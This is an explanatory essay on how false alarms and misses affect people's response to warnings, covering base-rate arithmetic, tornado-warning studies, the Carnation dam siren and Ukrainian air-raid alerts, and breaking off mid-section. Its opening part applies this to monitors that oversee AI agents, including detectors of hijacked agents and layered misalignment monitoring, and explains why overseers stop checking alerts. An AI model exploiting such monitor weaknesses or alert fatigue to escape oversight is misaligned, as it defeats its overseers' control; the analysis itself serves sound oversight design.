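# How false and missed warnings change people's reliance on automated alerts

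## How warnings go wrong and why most alerts about rare events are false

A warning system issues an alert when the evidence for a dangerous event reaches a set level, called the threshold. Tornado warnings, smoke detectors and cockpit collision alarms all work roughly like this, as do the monitors that companies now run over AI agents. An agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks such as sending e-mail or editing files. A monitor is a second automated system that watches the agent and flags what looks dangerous. An overseer is the person who decides what to do about the flag.

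People who live or work with a warning system learn from its errors. They may ignore the next alert after a false alarm, or stop assuming that silence means safety after a disaster that came without warning. Measuring how strong these effects are takes field studies and experiments. Part of the problem, though, doesn't depend on how people react. When an event is rare enough, simple arithmetic means that most alerts about it are false, even if the detector is good.

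### The two-by-two table

Either the event happens or it doesn't, and either the system warns or it stays silent. That makes four outcomes:

| | Event happens | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | hit (H) | false alarm (F) |
| No warning | missed event, or miss (M) | correct silence (C) |

Every measure of a warning system comes from the counts in these cells.

- The detection rate is H / (H + M), the share of real events that the system warned of.
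- The false positive rate is F / (F + C), the share of harmless cases that set off a warning.
- The false alarm ratio is F / (H + F), the share of issued warnings that turn out false.
- The base rate is (H + M) divided by all cases, or how often the event occurs at all.

The false positive rate and the false alarm ratio have the same numerator, and writers often confuse them, partly because "false alarm rate" can mean either. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) is a correction by meteorologists who had confused the two themselves. They reviewed 26 articles that used the terms in the American Meteorological Society's journals and found that 10 departed from the accepted definitions.

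The false positive rate and the false alarm ratio can differ widely for the same forecasts. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group under the World Meteorological Organization, uses an invented year of daily rain forecasts as a teaching example, with 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct silences. Rain was wrongly forecast on 15% of dry days (the false positive rate), and 32% of the rain forecasts were false (the false alarm ratio). The gap was much larger for the tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley began issuing in March 1884, twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives the counts as 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct silences. Finley wrongly predicted a tornado in only 2.6% of the cases without one, but 72% of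 his tornado forecasts were false.

The difference arises because rain fell on 29% of the days in the invented year, while tornadoes occurred in only 1.8% of Finley's cases. If the rain forecaster had warned of tornadoes that rare, with the same detection rate and false positive rate, 91% of the warnings would have been false.

Finley's record also shows why the share of correct forecasts is a poor measure of a warning system. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had always forecast "no tornado."

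Sorting warnings into the table requires deciding what counts as the event. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down inside the warned area while the warning is in force. By this definition, about three quarters of its tornado warnings are false. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), asked members of the public what a false alarm is and got widely varying answers. A family whose neighbours lost a roof to the wind may not consider the warning false, even if forecasters do.

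### A monitor that checks 100,000 actions

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 actions by AI agents, of which 100 are harmful. Its detection rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%. It catches 90 of the harmful actions and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless actions, which is 999. The overseer therefore receives 1,089 alerts, of which 90, about 8%, are true.

Now let the agents behave better, so that only 10 actions in the 100,000 are harmful. The monitor is exactly as good as before.

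| | 100 harmful actions | 10 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90 | 9 |
| Misses | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 999 | about 1,000 |
| Correct silences | 98,901 | about 98,990 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Share of silences that are right | 99.99% | 99.999% |

Bayes' theorem gives the share of alerts that are true as *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. An alert from this monitor is strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of harm by *d*/*f*, which is 90. But the odds start at 1 to 999, so an alert raises them only to about 1 to 11. With 10 harmful actions, the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to about 1 to 111.

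Even a monitor that caught all 100 harmful actions would raise the share of true alerts only from 8.3% to 9.1%. To make half the alerts true, the designers would have to cut the false positive rate elevenfold, to 0.09%. If there were only 10 harmful actions, they would have to cut it to 0.009%.

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, with two break-ins that touch ten records each. Even if the alarm catches every break-in, a false positive rate of one in 100,000 makes a third of the alarms false. At one in 1,000, about 98% are false. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how common an event is when judging what a positive result means.

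Tests of AI monitors show a similar pattern. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors meant to catch AI agents that have followed instructions an attacker planted in something the agents read. One detector caught 77% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19% of the rest. If half of all sessions were hijacked, about 80% of its alerts would be true. If 2% were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alerts would be true, or roughly twelve false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were hijacked, 0.4% would be true.

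Published scores tend to describe something like the 50% case. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied that share. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) likewise criticizes benchmarks for fixing the frequency of misuse far above any rate that a deployed monitor would meet. Such scores can even mislead a buyer about which of two detectors to pick. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of software that spots AI-generated images, the ranking of a single detector and an ensemble of several reverses once fakes are rare. At a base rate of 1%, 57% of the single detector's alerts would be true, compared with 13% for the ensemble, which has a false positive rate about nine times as high.

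The textbook calculation assumes that a detector's true and false positive rates stay the same when the base rate changes, but they may not. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues describe flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, 11.7% of its alerts would be true if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless cases used to measure it.

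Unlike its alerts, the monitor's silences in the example are right 99.99% of the time, mostly because 99.9% of actions are harmless. Even if the monitor were unplugged, its silence would be right 99.9% of the time. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. When intrusions are this rare, the probability that a silence is correct stays close to 1 whatever the detection rate.

So an overseer learns very little about a monitor from the silences that turn out fine. Someone who spot-checked 100 silent actions a day would find a miss about once every 99 days. If they checked alerts instead, they would find eleven false ones for every true one. Overseers therefore learn about false alarms daily but hardly ever learn about misses, unless a miss does visible damage.

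### What moving the threshold can and cannot do

Most detectors give each case a score and sound an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Because the scores of harmful and harmless cases overlap, lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones.

Wickens and Colcombe built this trade-off between missed conflicts and false alarms into two experiments with student pilots, reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007). The pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying while an imperfect alert monitored for aircraft on a collision course. At a neutral threshold, the alert caught 36 of 46 conflicts and sounded falsely for 10 of 34 harmless passes. Lowering the threshold raised both counts by six, to 42 conflicts caught and 16 false alarms.

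The exchange was even only because conflicts made up more than half the cases. When events are rare, avoiding each miss adds many more false alarms. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this, often treats the harmful and harmless scores as two bell curves of equal width and measures the detector's sensitivity, *d′*, as the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The pilots' alert had a *d′* of about 1.3. The example monitor, which has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, is much more sensitive, with a *d′* of about 3.6. The first three rows below show this monitor at different thresholds, with 100 harmful actions in 100,000. The last row shows an even more sensitive monitor, with a *d′* of about 5.4.

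| | Detection rate | False positive rate | Misses | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 70% | 0.1% | 30 | 100 | 41% |
| Original threshold | 90% | 1% | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| Low threshold | 99% | 10% | 1 | 9,990 | 1% |
| Better monitor | 99% | 0.1% | 1 | 100 | 50% |

Moving from the original threshold to the low one catches nine more harmful actions and adds 8,991 false alarms, or 999 for each extra catch. That can still be worthwhile if a miss is serious enough; the Joint Working Group gives fog at airports as a case where deliberate over-warning may be justified. But changing the threshold cannot reduce both misses and false alarms; only using the better monitor does.

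Some false positive rates may be impossible to reach at any threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that if 3% of harmless cases receive the highest score a monitor can give, any threshold that flags anything has a false positive rate of at least 3%.

Checking alerts again with a different instrument is one way to get the information a better detector needs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers in the company's monitoring of its own agents, from probes of the model's internal activity through automated reviewers to a human response. If the 1,089 alerts in the example go to a second monitor with the same error rates, it passes on 81 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so 89% of the alerts that reach the overseer are true. The second monitor also misses nine more harmful actions, bringing the total missed to 19. These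 figures assume that the two monitors err independently. If both miss the same harmful actions disguised as innocent ones, or flag the same odd but harmless ones, the second layer adds much less.

### Two kinds of trust, and two ways to lose it

Alerts and silences carry different information, so it makes sense to study people's responses to them separately. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students do a detection task in a simulated production plant, aided by a yes-or-no warning indicator. The results led Meyer to suggest that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) develops the distinction between compliance, which means acting as if there is danger when an alert sounds, and reliance, which in this narrow sense means acting as if all is well when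 no alert sounds.

A rational person's compliance should depend on the share of alerts that are true, and their reliance should depend on the share of silences that are right. False alarms should therefore weaken compliance, and misses should weaken reliance. In the monitor example, if the false positive rate rises from 1% to 10% and the detection rate stays the same, the share of alerts that are true falls from 8% to under 1%, but silences are still right 99.99% of the time. An overseer who stopped trusting the silences because of the extra false alarms would be making a mistake.

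False alarms may also make people rely less on a system when it signals that there is no threat. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students search blurred images for the digit 3 after a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat"). Changing how often the green cue was right made no measurable difference to how students treated the red one, as predicted by the theory that people respond to the two cues independently. But when the red cue was right only 75% of the time, students gave no weight to the green cue, although 90% of green cues were right. Each comparison rests on about thirty students, and the researchers could not determine why this happened. One explanation they suggest is that people fear misses more than false alarms, so any sign of a faulty system makes them check for themselves.

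Compliance also comes in degrees. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang distinguish blind compliance from verified compliance. When a smoke detector sounds, a person who complies blindly leaves the building at once, while one who verifies looks for the fire first. This distinction matters when most alerts are false. An overseer who has seen that 92% of alerts are false has good reason to stop treating each one as an emergency, but probably goes too far by no longer looking at them, since about one in twelve is a real harmful action and looking may take little effort. Whether a drop in response after false alarms is an error of judgement therefore depends on how far the response falls and how much effort a check takes.

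The cry-wolf effect, named after the fable, occurs when people respond less to warnings because earlier ones were false. Researchers usually credit the idea to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who wrote about it in 1984. Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less because they get so many alerts, whether or not the alerts are true. A monitor that sent an overseer 1,000 accurate alerts a day could cause fatigue without a single false alarm. Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring an alarm that was mostly wrong, even if there were few enough alarms to investigate them all. That would be a pure cry-wolf effect, but Axelsson offered it as a belief and noted that nobody had yet tested it in computer security.

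Outside the laboratory, fatigue and disbelief are hard to distinguish because lowering the threshold increases both the number of alerts and the share that are false. In the table of thresholds above, moving from the high setting to the low one raises the number of alerts from 170 to more than 10,000 and the false share from 59% to 99%. If people then respond less, either could be the reason. To separate them, a researcher has to vary the number of alerts while holding the false share fixed, or the reverse. The distinction matters in practice because grouping alerts together or hiring more reviewers might relieve fatigue but would not restore people's belief in the warnings.

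It is also hard to measure how warnings affect people's behavior. A person who would have gone to the cellar anyway after seeing the sky is not complying with the siren, so Wiczorek and colleagues measured both compliance and reliance against how the same students decided without any cues. Averages can also hide differences between individuals. By the last quarter of Schuler and Yang's experiment, about fifteen of the 41 participants almost always followed alerts without checking, and about as many almost never did, but the average of 54% looks like moderate trust.

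People's reports can also differ from their actions. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people shortly after tornado warnings and compared their answers with their county's official false alarm ratio. The ratio predicted whether people had taken protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were.

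## Tornado warnings: do false alarms stop people taking shelter?

Tornado warnings are probably the best place outside the laboratory to look for a cry-wolf effect, because most of them are false and the proportion of false warnings varies across the United States. If false alarms make people ignore warnings, people in areas with high false alarm ratios should take shelter less often, and tornadoes there should hurt more of them. Two statistical studies of casualties found this pattern, as did a set of telephone interviews soon after real storms. A larger survey in the Southeast did not find it. A modest cry-wolf effect seems more likely than none, but no study has yet shown that false alarms, rather than something else about those areas, cause the extra casualties or the weaker response.

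### How often the warnings are wrong

A local weather office issues a tornado warning when someone has seen a tornado or radar indicates one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025) explains. Sirens, television, radio and phone alerts carry it to the public. A tornado watch means only that conditions favour tornadoes, and it typically lasts six to eight hours.

The National Weather Service aims for a false alarm ratio of at most 71% and a detection rate of at least 72%. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the Commerce Department's inspector general, found that the service met its false alarm goal in nine of the twelve years up to 2022 but has not met its detection goal since 2011. About seven in ten warnings are false, and several of the yearly detection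 rates in NOAA's dataset *Severe weather warnings tornadoes* lie between 57% and 64%. Forecasters seem to have raised their threshold for issuing warnings after the deadly spring of 2011, which lowered both the false alarm ratio and the detection rate.

The service calculates its official detection rate by averaging the share of each tornado's minutes on the ground that fell inside a warning, so a tornado warned of only halfway through counts as half detected. Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, used a looser standard, counting a tornado as detected if a warning covered any part of its track. Their counts give a detection rate of about 70% for 1998–2017. The misses were mostly weak tornadoes. Forecasters warned of 67% of tornadoes rated EF0, the weakest of the six damage categories, but 95% of those rated EF3 and all 19 rated EF5.

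How people respond to these warnings is much less well documented. Bewley and colleagues found that the weather service has no data on it, and officials told them that the agency lacked the staff and budget to measure it formally. The evidence comes from academic studies, and the main ones date from 2009 to 2019.

### Deaths and injuries where false alarms are common

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes that struck between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. After controlling for factors including the tornado's strength and how far ahead the warning came, they found that tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the local ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly, a typical-sized difference between areas). The result held when they calculated the ratio over different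 areas and periods. They estimate that the fall in the national ratio over those years cut deaths by 4–11%.

Cho and Kurdzo came to the question from radar engineering. To put a money value on weather radars, they needed to know how casualties depend on warnings, so they fitted a model to US tornadoes from 1998 to 2017. It predicts the logarithm of a tornado's expected casualties from five things:

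- the number of people in its path
- the energy of its winds
- the share of those people who live in mobile homes
- whether there was a warning
- the area's past false alarm ratio

The coefficient on the false alarm ratio, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.579. A rise of ten percentage points therefore multiplies expected casualties by *e*^0.0579, or about 1.06. Based on the published standard error, the 95% range is roughly 3% to 9% more casualties. This increase is small compared with the benefit of the warning itself, which cuts casualties by 55% in the same model. It is also smaller than the effect of a ten-point rise in the share of people in mobile homes, which increases expected casualties by about 16%.

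The two studies agree, but they share seven years of data, and neither observed anyone ignoring a warning. This is a serious gap because, in Cho and Kurdzo's equation, a high false alarm ratio raises casualties by the same percentage whether or not forecasters warned of the tornado. A cry-wolf effect should appear mostly when there is a warning to ignore. If places with high ratios also suffer more casualties from tornadoes that came without warning, distrust of warnings is a poor explanation for the extra casualties.

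Other factors could also explain why false alarms and deaths rise together. Cho and Kurdzo list time of day and population density among the things that affect the false alarm ratio. They also note that time of day and season predict casualties, but they left both out because they weren't useful in their radar model. Storms at night could lead to many false alarms because spotters can see little, and to many deaths because people are asleep, even if nobody had lost trust in the forecasters.

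Casualties are also a noisy measure. NOAA pointed out in its reply to Bewley and colleagues that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, and half of those kill one person. Cho and Kurdzo pooled deaths with injuries for this reason.

### What people reported doing

Asking people what they did measures compliance more directly. Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people after 17 storms between 2008 and 2010, calling landlines within about a month of each storm. They averaged each county's official false alarm ratio over three years.

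That ratio enters the regression in percentage points, so a coefficient of −0.020 means that each extra point multiplies the odds of taking any protective action by *e*^−0.020, or 0.98. Ten extra points multiply the odds by 0.82. For taking shelter, compared with doing nothing, the coefficient is −0.049, and ten extra points multiply the odds by 0.61. If people in one county split evenly between sheltering and doing nothing, about 38% would shelter in a similar county with a ratio ten points higher.

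The interviewers also recorded a middle response, which was to look for more information or protect property. A ten-point rise in the false-alarm rate multiplied the odds of this response, compared with doing nothing, by 0.76, a smaller fall than for sheltering. If false alarms only taught people to check before acting, these odds should not have fallen. It looks as if some people switched from sheltering to checking, while others stopped doing either.

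These results are less certain than the published figures suggest. The regression's fit statistics imply that it used only about 370 of the 804 people for the first result and about 320 for the second, presumably because the others had skipped a question. More importantly, those people lived in at most 17 counties, so the county ratio takes at most 17 values. An ordinary regression treats each respondent as separate evidence about the ratio, although people in the same county faced the same storm and heard the same broadcasters, so it must understate the uncertainty. Only 11% of the sampled phone numbers produced an interview, and women, white people and over-65s were overrepresented. Seventeen respondents lived in the Bronx, where the tornado came without a warning that anyone could have obeyed. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result.

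The odds of taking any action were also less than half as high for people without a household emergency plan as for people with one. In the regression, that gap equals the effect of a difference of nearly 40 points in the false alarm ratio.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, looked for the same effect in a much larger sample and didn't find it. They ran four online surveys in the summer of 2016, with 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states, and matched people to their county's false alarm ratio over the previous five years. Respondents said whether they had taken action, such as going to a safe place or collecting supplies, after an alert about a past tornado. Neither the county's false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted their answers. People who thought false alarms were more frequent were slightly more likely to report taking action.

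In Lim and colleagues' regressions, the actual false-alarm ratio runs from 0 to 1, so their odds ratios of 1.76 and 1.34 are for a change from no false alarms to only false alarms. The table puts the main results on a common scale.

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Outcome | Change for ten points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Kurdzo | Actual local ratio | Deaths and injuries | About 6% more |
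| Trainor and colleagues | Actual county ratio | Any protective action | Odds 18% lower |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual county ratio | Shelter rather than nothing | Odds 39% lower |
| Lim and colleagues | Actual county ratio | Any protective action | Odds 3–6% higher, not statistically significant |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived frequency, 0–100 | Any protective action | Odds 8% higher |

Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to issue a warning when they are unsure, but Simmons said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that there is merit in cutting false alarms, even if it means missing some storms.

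### What people say they would do

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, studied how warning errors might weaken people's response. In a large regional survey, people who thought their warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and those with less trust were less likely to choose protective action in response to a hypothetical warning. A comparison with the service's archives showed that beliefs about accuracy depended partly on the area's actual record and partly on people's knowledge and demographic characteristics.

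Misses are part of this chain as well as false alarms, which is a little surprising, because misses should weaken reliance (trusting that no warning means no danger) but not compliance (acting on a warning). If anything, a service that misses many tornadoes may warn only on strong evidence, so its warnings would deserve more attention. Ripberger and colleagues' results suggest that many people instead hold one general opinion of the forecasters, which any error can lower. But the survey linked both kinds of error to overall trust in the service, so it was poorly suited to detecting two separate kinds of trust.

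Lim and colleagues summarize two other studies of expected or likely sheltering, which add a little evidence in the same direction. Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017) surveyed undergraduates in Nebraska and found that those who perceived a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to seek shelter. Lindell and colleagues (2016) found that people with more experience of false alarms expected to shelter less, but the correlation was very weak and could easily be due to chance.

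### Why the studies disagree

Chance alone does not easily explain why Trainor and colleagues' results differ from Lim and colleagues'. Trainor and colleagues estimate that the odds of taking action fall by 18% for each ten-point rise in the false alarm rate. Lim and colleagues' standard errors are compatible with a fall of at most 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other. Accounting for the clustering of respondents in 17 counties widens Trainor's margin of error, so the two results may well overlap, but only if the true effect is much smaller than 18%.

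The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Trainor's interviewers asked about one named storm from a few weeks earlier. Lim and colleagues asked about a past tornado, which could have been years ago, and their question covered watches as well as warnings. Buying batteries during a six-hour watch counted as acting, just as running to the basement did, so this measure could hide a fall in sheltering. Ripberger and colleagues asked about an imaginary warning, which takes no effort to obey.

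The casualty results are compatible in size with Trainor's. If half the people in a tornado's path take shelter and sheltering halves their risk, a drop in the share who shelter to 38% would raise casualties by 8%, close to Cho and Kurdzo's 6%. The starting figures are invented, so this shows only that the two findings could describe the same behaviour.

#### People answer a different question about false alarms

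In surveys, people regularly underestimate how often tornado warnings are false alarms. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, although most of the counties had false alarm ratios above 50%. Lim and colleagues' respondents gave an average answer of 39 out of 100, while their counties' actual ratios averaged 87%, and the answers were uncorrelated with the actual ratios.

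But these questions were about how frequent false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false. The counties in Lim and colleagues' data averaged between twelve and thirteen warnings in five years. At a false alarm ratio of 87%, that means about two false alarms a year and one true warning every three years, so a resident would be right to call false alarms infrequent.

Other answers in the survey also suggest that people weren't estimating a ratio. If they had been, those who perceived many false alarms should have rated the alerts as inaccurate, but the two ratings were almost unrelated. People who gave a high number on either scale were more likely to report taking action. Some people may choose higher numbers whatever the question. People who took shelter may also be more likely to remember that no tornado came. Either would explain why people who perceived more false alarms reported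 more action, even if false alarms didn't encourage anyone to shelter.

People also define false alarms differently, which adds to the mismatch. When Trainor's interviewers asked people to describe a false alarm, 41% gave something near the official meaning, a reasonable warning that didn't come true, such as "a funnel cloud that never touched down". Another 35% described a warning that nobody had good reason to issue, and some of them accused forecasters of lying. About 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm. The rest gave vague answers or didn't know. By the second group's standard, a careful forecaster with a 75% false alarm ratio might never have issued a false alarm. In an earlier study of three southern states, which Lim and colleagues cite, residents used a broader definition and counted even a watch as false if no tornado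 clearly appeared.

These differences help explain why perceived and actual ratios don't match, but not why the two teams' findings on actual ratios conflict, because both teams took those ratios from official warning records. In Trainor and colleagues' regressions, people's definitions also didn't predict whether they took action.

#### The Southeast may be different

Lim and colleagues studied a region where the false-alarm ratio is very high for nearly everyone. About 30% of their respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false. If most of the cry-wolf effect appears as the ratio rises from 50% to 80%, a survey of people already above that range would miss it. Trainor and colleagues, by contrast, drew their counties from across the country, from Oklahoma to Minnesota and New York.

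The studies were also done at different times. In April 2011, after Trainor's interviews and before Lim's surveys, tornadoes killed 252 people in Alabama in a single day. People who remembered that day may have kept taking shelter despite many later false alarms. Phone alerts had also become common by 2016, so people no longer had to depend on a siren or a television.

Housing probably accounts for less of the disagreement than one might expect. Mobile home residents die in tornadoes at higher rates than other people (Liu, Egnoto and Lim, 2019, *How Mobile Home Residents Understand and Respond to Tornado Warnings*), so deaths in an area with many mobile homes and many false alarms could look like a cry-wolf effect. But Cho and Kurdzo adjust for mobile homes in their model and still find higher casualties where false alarm ratios are high. Complacency doesn't seem to explain the deaths in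 mobile homes either. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, mobile home residents were as likely as others to report taking action, and less likely to say they would second-guess a warning after a false alarm.

### How behaviour could follow a ratio that people can't report

In Trainor and colleagues' regressions, the official false alarm ratio predicted whether people acted, but it didn't predict their ratings of how often false alarms happened, and those ratings didn't predict action either. Whatever connects the ratio to behaviour doesn't seem to be an opinion that people can state in an interview.

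People can learn from false alarms without counting them. Someone who has gone to the basement several times for nothing may feel less urgency at the next siren without ever wondering what share of warnings are false. The weather service has no routine way of telling the public that a warning turned out false. Habits can also spread between people. A newcomer whose neighbours stay on the porch during warnings may do the same, without having lived through the false alarms that formed the habit.

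Differences between counties' false alarm ratios are hard for households to notice. At the warning rate in the counties Lim and colleagues studied, a household would get seven or eight warnings in the three years that Trainor and colleagues used, so a ten-point difference in the ratio would amount to less than one false alarm. It is hard to believe that one extra false alarm in three years would cut the odds of sheltering by 39%.

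Even a correct warning looks false to most of the people who receive it. Cho and Kurdzo put the average warned area at 967 square kilometres since 2007, when the service began drawing warnings around storms instead of whole counties. The average EF3 tornado, strong enough to wreck houses, damages about 6 square kilometres. So at least 99% of the warned area escapes damage even when the forecaster is right and the tornado is severe. Many people in that area will hear about the damage on the news, and some will count it as a near miss. But a household that judged warnings only by whether its own home was damaged would see almost no difference between a county with a 70% false-alarm ratio and one with 80%.

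People also hear about warnings outside their own county, because television stations cover whole regions. Simmons and Sutter found the effect on casualties using false alarm ratios calculated for areas of several sizes. This makes it more plausible that people learn from false alarms than the county figures alone suggest. But the effect Trainor and colleagues estimated is so large that it probably also reflects some other difference between the counties, or chance in a sample of 17.

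Researchers could get better evidence by following the same households through a series of true and false warnings, as Trainor and colleagues recommend, to see whether a family that sheltered during a false alarm shelters at the next warning. They could more easily check whether high false alarm ratios raise casualties only in tornadoes that forecasters warned of, or equally in those they missed, because Cho and Kurdzo's dataset already records both kinds.

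## Evacuation orders, sirens and air-raid alerts: near misses, malfunctions and fatigue

The tornado studies count every false alarm the same way, but people who receive a warning can often see why it turned out false. They have little reason to doubt the forecasters when a hurricane turns away at the last moment, and researchers found no cry-wolf effect after a hurricane narrowly missed South Carolina. But a siren set off by a short circuit gives people good reason to doubt it, and many people in a small town in Washington State lost confidence in a dam siren that kept malfunctioning. The number of alerts seems to matter too. In Ukraine, people's response to air-raid alerts weakened over several months of war, although it is hard to say how much of this was fatigue and how much was learning.

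### Hurricanes that missed

Barnes and colleagues, in *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), proposed scoring warnings by degree of error instead of as right or wrong. On such a scale, an evacuation order for a hurricane that comes ashore in the next state is a close call, and an order issued when there is no storm is a much worse error. The two-by-two table counts both as false alarms. If people forgive close calls, two forecast offices with the same false alarm ratio could affect the public quite differently, and a study that relies on the ratio would not show the difference.

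Hurricanes Bertha and then Fran prompted evacuations of the South Carolina coast in 1996, but both struck North Carolina instead, as Dow (1998) explained in a talk. Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a cry-wolf effect during Fran, after Bertha had missed, and did not find one, according to Dillon in *Close encounters*. Their study has an advantage over the tornado comparisons, because the same stretch of coast faced both orders within a year. But it covers only one earlier false alarm, and if Fran looked more dangerous than Bertha, the extra fear could have hidden a small loss of trust.

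Near misses can also make people complacent without making them doubt the forecasters. Someone whose house survives a storm may conclude that they were lucky, or that the house is safe. Dillon argues that the kind of near miss affects what people do next time. In experiments with imagined hurricanes, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin found that people who learned only that earlier storms had done no harm were less inclined to protect themselves. When the description stressed how close those storms had come to causing harm, people became more cautious.

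This problem differs from the cry-wolf effect, and more accurate forecasts would not solve it. Even when a storm forecast is perfect, a family that stayed at home and came to no harm may decide to stay next time. Telling people afterwards how near the damage came might help more.

### A siren that kept malfunctioning

Carnation is a town of about 2,200 people in Washington State, downstream of a dam that supplies Seattle with drinking water. If the dam failed, the flood would arrive in about an hour and a half and could cover most of the town in 5 to 20 feet of water. On 28 July 2020 the town's sirens sounded with a message that the dam had failed and everyone should evacuate. Traffic blocked the roads. Some people drove through yards, and others abandoned their cars and climbed to higher ground.

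The Tolt dam's warning sirens sounded although nothing was wrong with the dam. Workers had drilled a hole in a control panel, and metal shavings had probably caused a short circuit, according to the City of Seattle's *Independent Review of the Tolt Early Warning System and Dam Safety* (2025). The sirens sounded for 38 minutes because operators in Seattle could not turn them off.

The magazine Nautilus counted eight false alarms in Carnation over four years. The independent reviewers list more than 15 incidents between July 2020 and March 2024, but at least nine were weekly tests that did not sound as planned, and two involved a separate siren at a Girl Scout camp.

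Several people describe a cry-wolf effect. The mayor, Jim Ribail, told the Valley Record that he went to the town's evacuation hill during three of the false alarms "and no one showed up" (*A Tolt Dam failure is unlikely, but not impossible*, 2025). Collienne Becker, a resident who got stuck in traffic while trying to escape in 2020, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

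Compliance probably fell a long way, but nobody measured it, and the empty hill is weaker evidence of a fall than it seems. Some later soundings were much less alarming than the one in 2020; one came from a single siren and lasted about four seconds. People may also have left town by road. When a contractor accidentally set off a test two hours early in March 2024, some residents began to evacuate, and the senior centre drove people out in its vans.

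Responding less was not clearly a mistake. Engineers put the chance of the dam failing at about 1 in 10,000 a year. At two false alarms a year, residents should expect roughly 20,000 false alarms for every true one, so it makes sense to check before fleeing. The flood's travel time gives them time for a quick check, although nobody has studied how long the town would take to evacuate.

In 2020, however, residents had no good way to check. Town officials tried to contact Seattle and got no response. Emergency dispatchers learned after nine minutes that the alarm was false, but police and firefighters began announcing this only after about 15 minutes, and automated phone messages went out after 34. The reviewers suggest that the town could drop the spoken message and use a single siren pattern, which residents would treat as a cue to look for information. The official advice would then be to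 verify an alarm before complying with it.

The reviewers also distinguish between isolated and repeated errors. From experience elsewhere, they conclude that false alarms generally don't make people less willing to respond and can teach them what to do, but that frequent tests, unplanned soundings and multiple false alarms damage a system's credibility. Both conclusions have some support in Carnation, where the senior centre's director said the experience had left staff better prepared. Responses to a single false alarm can also differ widely. In January 2018, people in Hawaii received a false phone alert about an incoming missile, and officials took 38 minutes to correct it. Nautilus reported that, in a later survey, at least one person said they could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be readier next time.

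For decades, Carnation's siren sounded a test every Wednesday at noon, and residents learned to ignore it then and to run at any other time. While that rule held, about fifty tests a year did little to weaken the siren as a warning. The malfunctions broke the rule because the siren now sounded at other times when there was no danger. Repairs did not end the false alarms. The new system sounded an accidental test in March 2024, only three months after it had fully entered service.

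Malfunctions may also make people distrust things other than the siren. The federal regulator wrote that the false alarms seemed to have reduced confidence in the dam's safety, although no fault in the dam had caused any of them.

### Months of air-raid alerts in Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukrainians received air-raid alerts through a phone app, sirens and social media. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) matched 3,256 alerts between March and September to location data from 17 million mobile devices, about 60% of those in the country. For each alert, the study measured how far devices moved each minute, from ten minutes before the alert to thirty minutes after. Movement was steady before the alerts and rose sharply after them, so the alerts very probably caused the rise. But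 people responded much less in July to September than in the spring.

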